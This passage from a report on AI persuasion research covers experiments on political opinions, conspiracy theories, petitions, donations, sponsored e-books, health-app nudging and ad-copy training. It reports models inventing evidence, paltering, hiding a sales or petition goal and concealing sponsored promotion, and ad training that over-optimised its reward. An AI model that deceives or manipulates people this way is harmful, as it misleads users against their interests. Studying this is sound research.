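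The information prompt lowered accuracy for every model in the table above. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points for the Llama models. The March 2025 GPT-4o was much more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. In the 500 conversations that combined the most persuasive conditions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

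More persuasive models weren't always less accurate. When the researchers gave models of different sizes the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same.

AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK government institute that helped to run the study, suggests that false claims are more likely to be a side effect of making so many claims than to persuade better than true ones. A model pushed to produce more facts may eventually run out of reliable ones.

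The researchers tested this by telling the largest Llama to use made-up information. Persuasion fell by 0.7 points, a difference that chance could explain. But the share of accurate claims fell by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak.

A comparison across conditions in the third experiment supports the same conclusion. Each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. The conditions differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that people recognised the inaccurate claims as false, but it is evidence against the idea that the models gained their advantage by lying.

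### Arguing for conspiracy theories

A model can often find true facts to support either side of a political issue, but this is much harder for a conspiracy theory that nearly all the evidence contradicts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI fact-checker rated about nine in ten of these theories as false. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that argued either for or against the theory.

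The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with extra training to remove its safeguards, and the prompt allowed it to invent evidence. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against, a difference that chance could explain. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o with the same permission to invent evidence. The safeguards made almost no difference, as belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 points when it argued against.

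These figures are changes from before to after the chat. There was no separate control group because earlier studies had found almost no change after unrelated conversations. The participants had also picked topics on which they were undecided. The figures therefore aren't comparable with the effects in the political experiments.

In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. This difference favours the truth, but the averages do not show it.

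For the third experiment, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence from ordinary GPT-4o's prompt and told the model to always use accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11.0 points. Arguing for them raised belief by only 4.6 points, about three-fifths less than in the second experiment. The share of false claims in favour of the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

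The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of chats, the model failed to argue for the theory, and often argued against it once it began listing accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those chats. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of its earlier effect. By rough arithmetic, the chats where it didn't comply account for a little under half of the total fall in its effect, and weaker arguments account for the rest. The researchers recruited participants for each experiment separately, so this comparison is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

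In the fourth experiment, researchers allowed four leading models of the time to invent evidence and asked them to argue for or against the theories.

| Model | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory (points) | Share of its supporting claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | +16.1 | 89% |
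| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so a developer can evidently build in this resistance without relying on the operator to ask for honesty. The other three developers either hadn't tried or hadn't succeeded. Of the three models that complied, Claude raised belief the most and had the lowest rate of false claims, which again suggests that a model that makes more false claims isn't necessarily more persuasive.

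In the fourth experiment, people also wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat, and rated how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by 9 points at most, even with models that had greatly increased belief in the theory. People seemed more careful about what they would say in public than about what they believed.

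### Whether persuasion needs falsehood

In these experiments, requiring accuracy did not make the model less persuasive when the position it argued for was true. When GPT-4o was told to be accurate, only 4% of its claims were false, and it talked people out of conspiracy theories just as well as it had without the instruction. A furniture shop with good sofas would probably lose few sales by requiring its chatbot to be truthful about them.

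Invented evidence helps a model argue for a false position, but the model can persuade people without much of it. In each of their first three experiments, Costello and colleagues analysed the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, and found that arguing for the theories still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. The models did this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, which is known as paltering. A shop's chatbot could do the same by praising a sofa's hardwood frame without mentioning that the fabric wears out in two years, and someone checking each claim separately would find nothing wrong.

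Corrections can undo the damage, at least right away. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory then learned that the model might have lied to them, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. But the correcting model had a full transcript of the deception and began within minutes, and few people outside an experiment would get that kind of help.

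Users' ratings would not have revealed the problem either. In the same experiment, people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it argued for the conspiracy theory (4.1 out of 5) than when it argued against it (3.8). They also found the model more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. A company that tracked only persuasion and customer satisfaction would have had reason to prefer the version that misled people.

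## From changing opinions to getting people to act

The experiments on British politics measured persuasion with a slider, which takes little effort to move, but a campaign wants votes and the sofa shop wants orders. Several of the same researchers therefore ran two more experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, in which AI models tried to get people to sign real petitions.

### Signing petitions

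The two studies cover 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. Each used eight petitions from existing campaigns, on subjects such as facial recognition, the treatment of mother pigs and the ban on work for asylum seekers. Participants rated their support for one petition on a seven-point scale, chatted with a model for two to ten turns and rated it again. They could then sign by typing their name and email address into a pop-up window, which passed them on to the petition's website. The model had instructions to get the person to sign without revealing that goal. About a fifth of participants chatted about something unrelated, such as recycling, and got the same chance to sign.

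The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Unlike points on an attitude scale, these are shares of people, so the second study got about 20 extra signatures for every 100 people who talked to a persuasive model. It used newer models, different prompts and two new petitions, so it's unclear which change explains its larger effect. The American nudge units had an average effect of 1.4 points, but they mostly sent letters and emails that people were free to ignore, whereas the participants in these studies were paid volunteers.

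The versions of the model that moved opinions most did not also collect the most signatures, as they should have if people signed because the model had changed their opinion. The correlation between the two effects across versions was only 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second.

The second study compared eight prompts. Five each used a different technique: emotional appeals, implementation intentions, identity labelling, commitment escalation or anticipated regret. One gave facts about the issue, and another gave facts about what a single person's action achieves. The last described all of these techniques and let the model choose. This combined prompt did best, raising signatures by 23.7 points. Information, the best strategy for changing opinions, did worst, at 16.2 points.

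The ranking of the eight prompts is uncertain because each had only about 1,000 participants. If all eight were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of about four points between the best and worst. The actual gap was 7.5 points. The information prompt probably gets fewer signatures than the combined prompt, but the order of the prompts in between means little.

The correlations are also uncertain. With only eight versions to compare, an observed correlation of 0.18 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Random error in both measurements also pulls a correlation towards zero. The studies found no evidence that effects on opinions predict effects on action, but they were too small to show that no such link exists.

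### Persuading the unconvinced and mobilising supporters

The researchers think that changing people's opinions and getting them to act are separate processes that work on different people. Opinions can change most among people who aren't yet convinced. Someone who already rates a petition seven out of seven can't rate it any higher, but may not have signed it yet.

Suppose a campaign tests two chatbots on the same 100 people, half of whom fully support its petition and half of whom are lukewarm. The first chatbot gives the lukewarm half good arguments, and each of them rates their support one point higher, but nobody signs. The second asks the supporters to sign now, and 20 do, though nobody's opinion changes. The campaign would prefer the first chatbot if it compared ratings and the second if it counted signatures.

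Signing a petition takes a minute and costs nothing. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to higher-stakes decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated.

In experiments at Google DeepMind, too, people's beliefs and actions did not always change together. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India one-sided information about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some got it by chatting with Gemini 3 Pro and the rest by reading a set of cards. The table shows how the chats compared with the cards.

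| Topic | Belief | Action without money | Action with money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Larger change | More people signed a petition | No clear difference in donations |
| Finance | Larger change | No clear difference in requests for a financial adviser | More people invested their bonus |
| Health | Mixed results | No clear difference in requests for a health adviser | No clear difference in paying for a trial |

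The petition result may reflect only the change in opinions. Everyone saw a petition that matched their final view, and the researchers counted only signatures on the side the model had argued for. A model that persuaded more people would therefore have collected more signatures even if it had done nothing to make supporters act. The charities and products were also made up, and participants learned this only at the end.

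### AI against expert humans

People can be better or worse than AI models at changing opinions or getting others to act. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with several groups of people in 18,978 conversations. The first three experiments measured opinions on British policies and gave the models the information prompt. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

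The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues for the contest, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. Another group was made up of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
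| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back and practised against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance.

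When the researchers held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' length and speed, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points, with a plausible range of −1.7 to 1.6. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear which mattered more. The limits also cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the earlier evidence on information density.

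The new data are less reassuring about accuracy. In the earlier political experiments, inaccurate claims had almost no association with persuasion. This time accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the other side had made things up.

The rules of the contest also favoured fast writers. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared answers might do better than the debaters. Still, no individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

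Most of the change in opinion had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the first two experiments and five months after the third. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

### Donations

The fourth experiment tested whether the AI's advantage extended to raising money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had spent seven years collecting for Save the Children. After chatting with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. This time the researchers prompted the model to explain what individual donations achieve, a strategy that had worked well in the petition experiments.

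Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, a difference of 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so most of the difference came from larger gifts.

Participants also rated how much their partner had used each of seven techniques. The AI scored higher on all seven, with the largest leads in helping people plan when and how to act (15.0 points) and building up commitments (12.6 points). These ratings are weak evidence of what the model did, because people who found a conversation convincing may have rated everything about it more highly.

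The contest took place in writing, while professional canvassers usually rely on meeting people in person. The money was also a small windfall that participants had just received. When the researchers offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, they detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers. A charity that depends on monthly donors would need a longer-lasting effect.

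### Purchases

The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues is the best recent randomised study of how AI conversations affect what people choose to buy. Participants browsed 5,495 real titles and expected to receive the one they picked. With an ordinary search page, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, barely more than the 20% expected by chance, even though sponsored books appeared near the top. With a chatbot instructed to push sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

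The chatbots praised the sponsored books in nearly every conversation, but they also undersold the others. They added warnings about books without a sponsor, and their descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Both warnings and flat descriptions of the alternatives predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise. These results are correlations, because the models chose their tactics during the conversations, and praise was too common for the researchers to estimate its effect well.

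The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell to 55.5% when they were warned in advance and saw a "Sponsored" label, but chance could explain the drop. When the researchers told the models to hide what they were doing, 40.7% still chose one, and only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

Between 30% and 39% of participants kept their book when offered a dollar instead, with no clear difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot must have created real conviction, since people who had merely given in would have taken the money. But more than 60% of every group did take the dollar, even though the average book cost $7.40, so few people in any group wanted their book very much. The chatbot had a large effect on which book people picked and no detectable effect on whether they wanted it. Changing which book people pick is valuable to a publisher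 paying for promotion, but much less valuable to a shop that earns the same on every title.

After the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share of people who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted the sponsored ones. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, which could be due to chance.

On the live shopping platform that Fang and colleagues studied, the chatbot raised the share of customers who bought something but did not clearly change the average amount each buyer spent. Those customers had arrived with a question, so in Fogg's terms the chatbot may have increased sales by removing an obstacle, without making anyone want the product more.

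Chatbots don't always outsell people either. Tannenbaum compared the sales chatbot Javo with the chat staff of 20 websites. Of the visitors who wrote to Javo, 11.26% went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, against 11.20% of those who wrote to a human. Javo cost less than a fiftieth as much per conversation. The comparison is imperfect because visitors could see whether they would be writing to an AI or a person, so different kinds of people may have started conversations with each.

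AI did worse than people when the action was unwelcome and expensive. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied phone calls to borrowers who had missed a loan payment. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting them to pay. Bringing in a human after six days closed much of the gap. But a year later, borrowers who had first heard from an AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those who had dealt only with humans, and were more likely to miss later payments.

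The AI in those calls was older than the models in the donation experiment, and it had to speak, so a newer system might do better. But giving away part of an unexpected pound is a very different decision from paying an overdue debt, and an AI's success with one is weak evidence that it would succeed with the other.

### Choosing what to train on

The reward model in the earlier political experiments learned to predict changes in opinion. A chatbot owner who wants signatures or sales could easily reuse such a model, because opinions are quick to measure and every survey respondent provides a number. The petition results suggest that reusing it may train the chatbot for the wrong outcome.

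The size of the problem depends on the correlation between the two effects. Suppose an owner tests many versions of a chatbot and keeps one that is z standard deviations better than average at changing opinions. If the relationship is linear and the correlation is ρ, that version should be on average

ρ × z

standard deviations better than average at getting people to act. For a version that is two standard deviations better on opinions, the expected gain in action is 0.36 standard deviations at a correlation of 0.18, and 0.1 at a correlation of 0.05. At a correlation of 0.8, which the second study's data might also allow, it would be 1.6. An owner therefore needs to measure the correlation for their own product before relying on opinions as a proxy.

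A chatbot tuned on opinions could still get people to act, since the information prompt raised signatures by 16.2 points. The campaign would miss the additional signatures from a better strategy, at most 7.5 points in the petition experiment. The training might also teach the chatbot to focus on the wrong people, because a reward for opinion change gives it no credit for talking to committed supporters, who may be the most likely to sign.

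The obvious alternative is to reward the action itself. This takes more data, since each person either signs or doesn't, and many would have signed anyway. The owner also needs a control group to estimate how many people signed because of the chatbot.

Javo's training came closer to this, since it favoured replies that had preceded progress towards a purchase. The chatbot proposed a concrete next step, such as adding an item to the basket, in 88% of its conversations, compared with 68% for GPT-5.2 on the same websites. In 60% of its conversations, the customer raised an objection that Javo resolved, compared with 39% for GPT-5.2. Tannenbaum did not test a version of Javo trained on customers' opinions, so the trial can't show how much the choice of outcome contributed to its higher sales.

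## Choosing the person, the moment and the message

If a campaign could tell undecided people from supporters, it could send arguments to the undecided and just ask the supporters to sign. Similarly, a reminder from the sofa shop on Saturday morning might bring one customer back and annoy another who was going to buy the sofa anyway. Systems that make these decisions usually choose from a short list of options and can be far simpler than a chatbot.

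### Contextual bandits

The standard method is the contextual bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown odds has to lose some money finding out which one pays best. "Contextual" means that the algorithm gets some information about the situation before each choice.

Suppose the shop's system decides every morning what to send each customer who has left a sofa in their basket. It repeats four steps:

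1. It observes the context, such as the day of the week and how often the customer has visited.
2. It chooses an action: a reminder, an offer of a fabric sample or no message.
3. It records the reward, for example whether the customer came back to the website that day.
4. It updates its estimate of how well that action works in that context.

"No message" has to be one of the options, because it serves as the control group.

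The system only observes the result of the action it took. If the reminder works on the first three customers and the system then sends it to everyone, it will never learn whether the fabric sample works better. It therefore has to balance exploitation, choosing what looks best so far, against exploration, trying options it knows less about. Regret is the reward the system misses over time by not always making the best choice. As Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, nobody can measure regret in a live system, because that would require already knowing the best choice.

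### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a common way to strike this balance. It chooses each option with a probability equal to the chance that the option is best, given the results so far.

Suppose reminder A has worked 6 times out of 10 and reminder B once out of 2. If every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally plausible at the start, then after s successes and f failures the plausible rates follow a curve called the Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution. For A this is Beta(7, 5), with an average of 0.58. For B it is Beta(2, 2), with an average of 0.50 and a much wider spread, because B has been tried only twice. The algorithm draws one random number from each curve and sends the reminder with the higher number. B's number is higher 38% of the time, so the algorithm still tries it often.

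| Record of A | Record of B | Chance that the algorithm sends B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1 of 2 | 38% |
| 6 of 10 | 1 of 3 (B fails next time) | 23% |
| 6 of 10 | 2 of 3 (B works next time) | 54% |
| 60 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 8% |

Early on, a single result changes the odds a lot. By the time each reminder has been tried 100 times, the algorithm mostly chooses A.

Most combinations of weekday, location and customer history would have almost no data, so a real system usually fits a regression instead of keeping a separate tally for each combination. In the regression, each feature of the context raises or lowers the expected reward. Thompson sampling then draws the regression's coefficients at random, rather than the success rates.

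### When today's message affects tomorrow's

A bandit treats every decision as separate, but people get tired of reminders. Suppose a reminder to walk adds 200 steps if the person got no reminder the day before, and only 60 if they did. A bandit sends one every day, because even 60 extra steps are better than none. Over ten days that adds 740 steps, while a reminder every other day would add 1,000.

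Full reinforcement learning can find the second schedule because it tries to maximise

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the reward from the current decision, R₂ is the reward from the next one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0 only the current reward matters, as in a bandit. In this example, skipping a day becomes the better choice once γ is above about 0.43.

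Planning ahead takes more data, because the system has to learn how people respond to each message and how that message changes their later responses. A new user provides only a few noisy observations a day and may delete the app if the early messages are bad.

### Reminders to walk

These methods are best documented in health apps, where phones and wristbands record the outcome and researchers publish the results. An app that decides from moment to moment whether and how to help someone is called a just-in-time adaptive intervention. HeartSteps, which suggests short walks, is one of the longest-running examples.

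In the first HeartSteps trial, an app chose up to five times a day for six weeks whether to send each of 44 inactive adults a suggestion. It chose at random, without a learning algorithm. This design, called a micro-randomised trial, compares the same person's behaviour with and without a message many times. On average, a suggestion to walk added 59 steps in the next half hour, an increase of 24%. At the start of the trial it added 271 steps, so most of the effect wore off within weeks. Suggestions to break up long periods of sitting had no detectable effect.

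The second version had to deal with this fading. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an algorithm that stops short of full reinforcement learning. It uses Thompson sampling to estimate the immediate benefit of a suggestion, taking its starting estimates from the first trial and updating them every night. It also keeps a "dosage" score for each person. At each of the five daily decision times, the app multiplies the score by 0.95 and adds 1 if it has sent a suggestion since the previous decision time. Someone who always gets a suggestion approaches a score of 20, and a day without any lowers the score by 23%. From the score, the algorithm estimates how much another suggestion now would reduce the person's future steps, and the larger that reduction, the less likely it is to send one.

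In simulations built from the first trial's data, this algorithm outperformed an ordinary Thompson sampling bandit for 29 of 37 people. Its first test on real users was less convincing. The eight pilot participants took an average of 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision time than in their first week, but there was no control group. One participant stopped responding to the suggestions, but the algorithm kept sending them 20 to 40% of the time. Another's response began to weaken about six days before the algorithm started to send fewer suggestions. The later trials were also small. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) uses data from 38 people in the second version and 44 in the third.

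Other teams have compared learning algorithms with simpler ways of sending messages. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. Daily steps rose by 19% among people who got texts chosen by a Thompson sampling algorithm, 1.6% among those who got random texts and 3.9% among those who got only a weekly question about their mood.

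The algorithm's choices may not have caused all of that gain. The group with the algorithm had the lowest average on the first day, 2,277 steps compared with about 3,500 and 3,700 in the other two groups, so it had more room to improve. It also received more messages, because the algorithm rarely chose to send nothing. The statistical model accounted for differences in people's starting levels but not in their trends, which tends to make a difference between groups' trends look more certain than it is. Among participants recruited online, the three groups' trends did not clearly differ.

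Google ran a much larger test on users of its Fitbit trackers. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2025), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)*, randomly assigned 13,463 people to four groups for 60 days. One group got no messages. The other three got messages from the same bank of 155, chosen at random for one group, by fixed rules based on a survey about what stopped them from exercising for another, and by reinforcement learning for the third.

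| Reinforcement learning compared with | Extra steps per day, month 1 | Extra steps per day, month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 296 | 210 |
| Random messages | 218 | 147 (could be chance) |
| Messages based on the survey | 238 | 135 (could be chance) |

Reinforcement learning's lead over no messages in the second month amounts to about two minutes of walking a day. None of the trial's four main comparisons, all in the second month, was statistically significant. The comparison between reinforcement learning and no messages was significant, but it wasn't one of the four. Lee and colleagues analysed only 57% of the people they randomised, because the others were too active at the start or had too little step data. The share was 59% in the reinforcement learning group and 55% in the group without messages, so the groups may no longer have been quite comparable.

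The first-month result is still good evidence that choosing the message and the time helped a little. It is less clear whether the effect faded, because the lead was smaller in the second month but a model of the daily trend showed no reliable decline. Summaries can overstate the trial's results. For example, the 2026 commentary *Is it Time to Better Harness Artificial Intelligence for Improving Lifestyle Behaviours?* reports a gain of 200 to 300 steps over random and survey-based messages after both one and two months.

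HeartSteps has gone back to random decisions for now. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a three-month trial with heart patients in which the app flips a coin twice a day, instead of five times, to decide whether to suggest some activity. The data will give the next learning algorithm better starting estimates.

### When a language model writes the message

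All of these apps chose from messages that people had written in advance. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) let a bandit choose the type of message and GPT-4 Turbo write it. The four types were tracking one's own progress, the benefits of exercise, the costs of inactivity and comparison with other people. The language model also received what the participant had written about their day. Song and colleagues compared this hybrid with random choice, a bandit alone, and a language model that did both jobs, with or without a record of the last ten days.

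Of the 93 people who enrolled, 54 actively took part in the 28 days of messages. They found the messages written by the language model more acceptable than the standard ones, but the hybrid did no better than the language model alone. Changes in motivation were small and noisy. Since the main outcomes were people's ratings, the trial can't show whether anyone walked more.

As written, the formula used by the bandit in this trial can learn which type of message people like best overall, but not that anxious people prefer one type and confident people another. It calculates the expected rating by adding one term for the person's situation to another for the type of message. The first term is the same for all four types, so it cancels out when the bandit compares them.

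The wider evidence has similar gaps. *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, a 2026 review, covers studies ranging from a controlled trial that measured behaviour to one in which people only rated messages that no user received.

### Steering people in simple games

Health apps try to help people do something they have signed up for. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan tested whether an algorithm could steer people towards a choice picked for them. They first trained a neural network to predict people's next choice in a game from their earlier choices and rewards. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second algorithm, the adversary, against this network before testing it on real players.

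In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. The adversary decided in advance which squares would give a reward on each turn, and tried to get players to choose one target square. It had to assign both squares the same number of rewards over the whole game, but players still chose the target about 70% of the time. The adversary placed many of the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it, so those rewards went unseen.

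In a second game, people had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another. The adversary ordered the shapes so that people made about a quarter more mistakes than when the order was random. In the third, people invested money with a partner who decided how much to return. The adversary played the partner and could learn either to keep as much as possible or to split the earnings fairly, depending on its reward.

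These results show that a model of how people learn can be accurate enough to steer them, even without any information about their personality. But the games were a favourable setting, because players had no reason to prefer one square to the other and the adversary controlled everything they could learn about the two. A customer choosing a sofa, by contrast, has preferences, a budget and other shops to look at.

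### Tailoring to personal traits

Another approach is to estimate someone's personality and write the message to match. The best-known evidence is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), who ran Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They estimated users' personalities from the pages they had liked. In one campaign, they showed extraverts and introverts either an outgoing or a quiet version of a beauty ad. Ads that matched the person's traits got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't.

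The purchase figure rests on about 390 sales among 3.1 million people, and much of the comparison was with deliberately mismatched ads. A shop wants to know whether tailored ads beat its best general ad, which is a harder test. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) also pointed out that Facebook's software chose which users saw each ad, so the groups that saw matched and mismatched ads may have differed in other ways.

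Language models make it easy to write a version of a message for every type of person. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's traits were more influential than unmatched ones, though they measured influence mostly by how persuasive participants rated the messages.

An earlier experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), measured opinions before and after a debate. The 900 participants debated either a person or GPT-4, and some opponents knew the participant's age, gender, education, politics and similar details. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that participants moved towards its side were 81% higher than with human opponents (plausible range 26% to 161%), equivalent to a rise in probability from 50% to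 64%. Without the details, GPT-4 did about as well as people.

The 81% combines the effect of personal data with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. The benefit of the data alone is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it, which is smaller and less certain.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) made that direct comparison in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They showed 8,587 people single messages written by GPT-4, some of them tailored to the reader's demographic and political profile. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that chance could explain. In the later British experiments, personal data added just 0.43 points.

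Selecting among tested messages may work better than rewriting them. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) first measured which existing messages worked on which kinds of people. When all the messages were about the same policy, sending each group its best message was at least 70% more effective than simpler strategies. But most of the advantage came from one of the two issues they studied, and targeting by more than one trait added no detectable benefit. They chose messages using data on how people had responded, whereas a language model given a profile has to predict what will work without such data. Google's Fitbit trial is consistent with this, since messages based on a survey of each person's obstacles did no better than random ones.

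Some newer systems estimate personality during the conversation. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026) describes a fundraising agent that predicts 81 numbers about the donor's personality after each exchange, then picks one of 27 strategies. The agent earned higher rewards with the personality estimates than without them, but a language model simulated the donors in the test. In the paper's sample conversation, the simulated donor mixes up the roles and asks the fundraiser whether giving $2 would feel comfortable.

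### Hypernudges

The legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" in 2017 for nudges that use large amounts of data to adjust themselves continuously. Unlike an ordinary nudge, such as fruit placed at eye level, which is the same for everyone, a hypernudge changes with each person's behaviour. It also sends data back to the company, which can reuse it elsewhere, and improves with what the company learns from other people. If a customer ignores today's reminder, tomorrow's may be different, and the next similar customer may start with the version that worked better. Yeung argues that asking for consent does little to make this influence legitimate. The customer can refuse each message but can't see the process that selected it, including whether it singles out people who are easier to exploit.

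HeartSteps and the Fitbit trial fit most of this description, and their measured effects were modest. One reason may be that predicting what someone will do is different from knowing how to change it. Suppose 40% of customers who have visited the sofa shop five times will buy, with or without a reminder. Among customers who have visited once, 3% will buy without a reminder and 6% with one. A system that sends reminders to the customers most likely to buy will have a 40% success rate but produce no extra sales. Sending the same reminder to 1,000 one-time visitors would produce 30 extra sales.

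Liao and colleagues found in data from the first HeartSteps trial that the number of steps someone had taken in the previous half hour strongly predicted how many they would take in the next, but did not significantly predict whether a suggestion would make a difference. Similarly, a personality profile may predict which sofa someone likes but not which message would persuade them to buy it.

The only reliable way to tell the difference is to keep withholding some messages at random. The second version of HeartSteps did this by keeping the chance of sending a suggestion between 10% and 80%. The sofa shop might lose a sale each time it holds back a reminder, so its owner has a reason to stop testing as soon as the system seems to work.

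## Training on clicks, reactions and time spent

The health apps mostly chose among messages that people had written in advance. A company with millions of users has enough clicks, reactions and replies to train the model that writes the messages. Meta has published details of two such systems, one for ads and one for its chatbot. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, has described a third.

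### Clicks on ads

Meta's ad-writing model, which Jiang and colleagues call AdLlama, suggests wordings that advertisers can use, edit or ignore. Each ad can run with up to five versions of the text, and Meta's software favours the ones that perform best.

The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Meta had fine-tuned it to imitate ads rewritten according to instructions such as "make clear" or "pose as a question".

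AdLlama's reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of competing wordings written by people, each with at least 2,000 views on Facebook. It picks the winner of a new pair about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its accuracy is low partly because click rates are noisy. Suppose people click on one ad 3.0% of the time and on another 3.3%. After 2,000 views each, the worse ad will be ahead in roughly 29% of cases, and the training data will label it the winner.

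A weak reward model can still be useful, because random errors in its scores tend to cancel out over the many ads the language model writes during training. Consistent errors, such as a slight preference for long ads, don't cancel out, and training amplifies them.

The team trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes at each step. The goal was to maximise

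E[r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α · length(y)]

Here x is the prompt containing the original ad and y is the model's version. The objective is the usual reward, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, minus α for each token (a word or word fragment) in y. If α were 0.01, an ad with 50 extra tokens would need a reward 0.5 higher to offset the length penalty.

Even with both penalties, the reward kept rising after the ads had started to include irrelevant or repetitive text. The team therefore saved copies of the model during training and chose one that hadn't been over-optimised, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

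In the live test, which ran from February to April 2024, AdLlama raised the click-through rate from the imitation model's 3.1% or so of views to about 3.3%. That is a relative gain of 6.7%, and the data are compatible with a gain from under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more versions of their ads, 19.9 on average instead of 16.8, although the number of ads stayed the same. Extra versions give Meta's software more to choose from, so part of the gain could come from better selection rather than better writing, and the main analysis doesn't separate the two.

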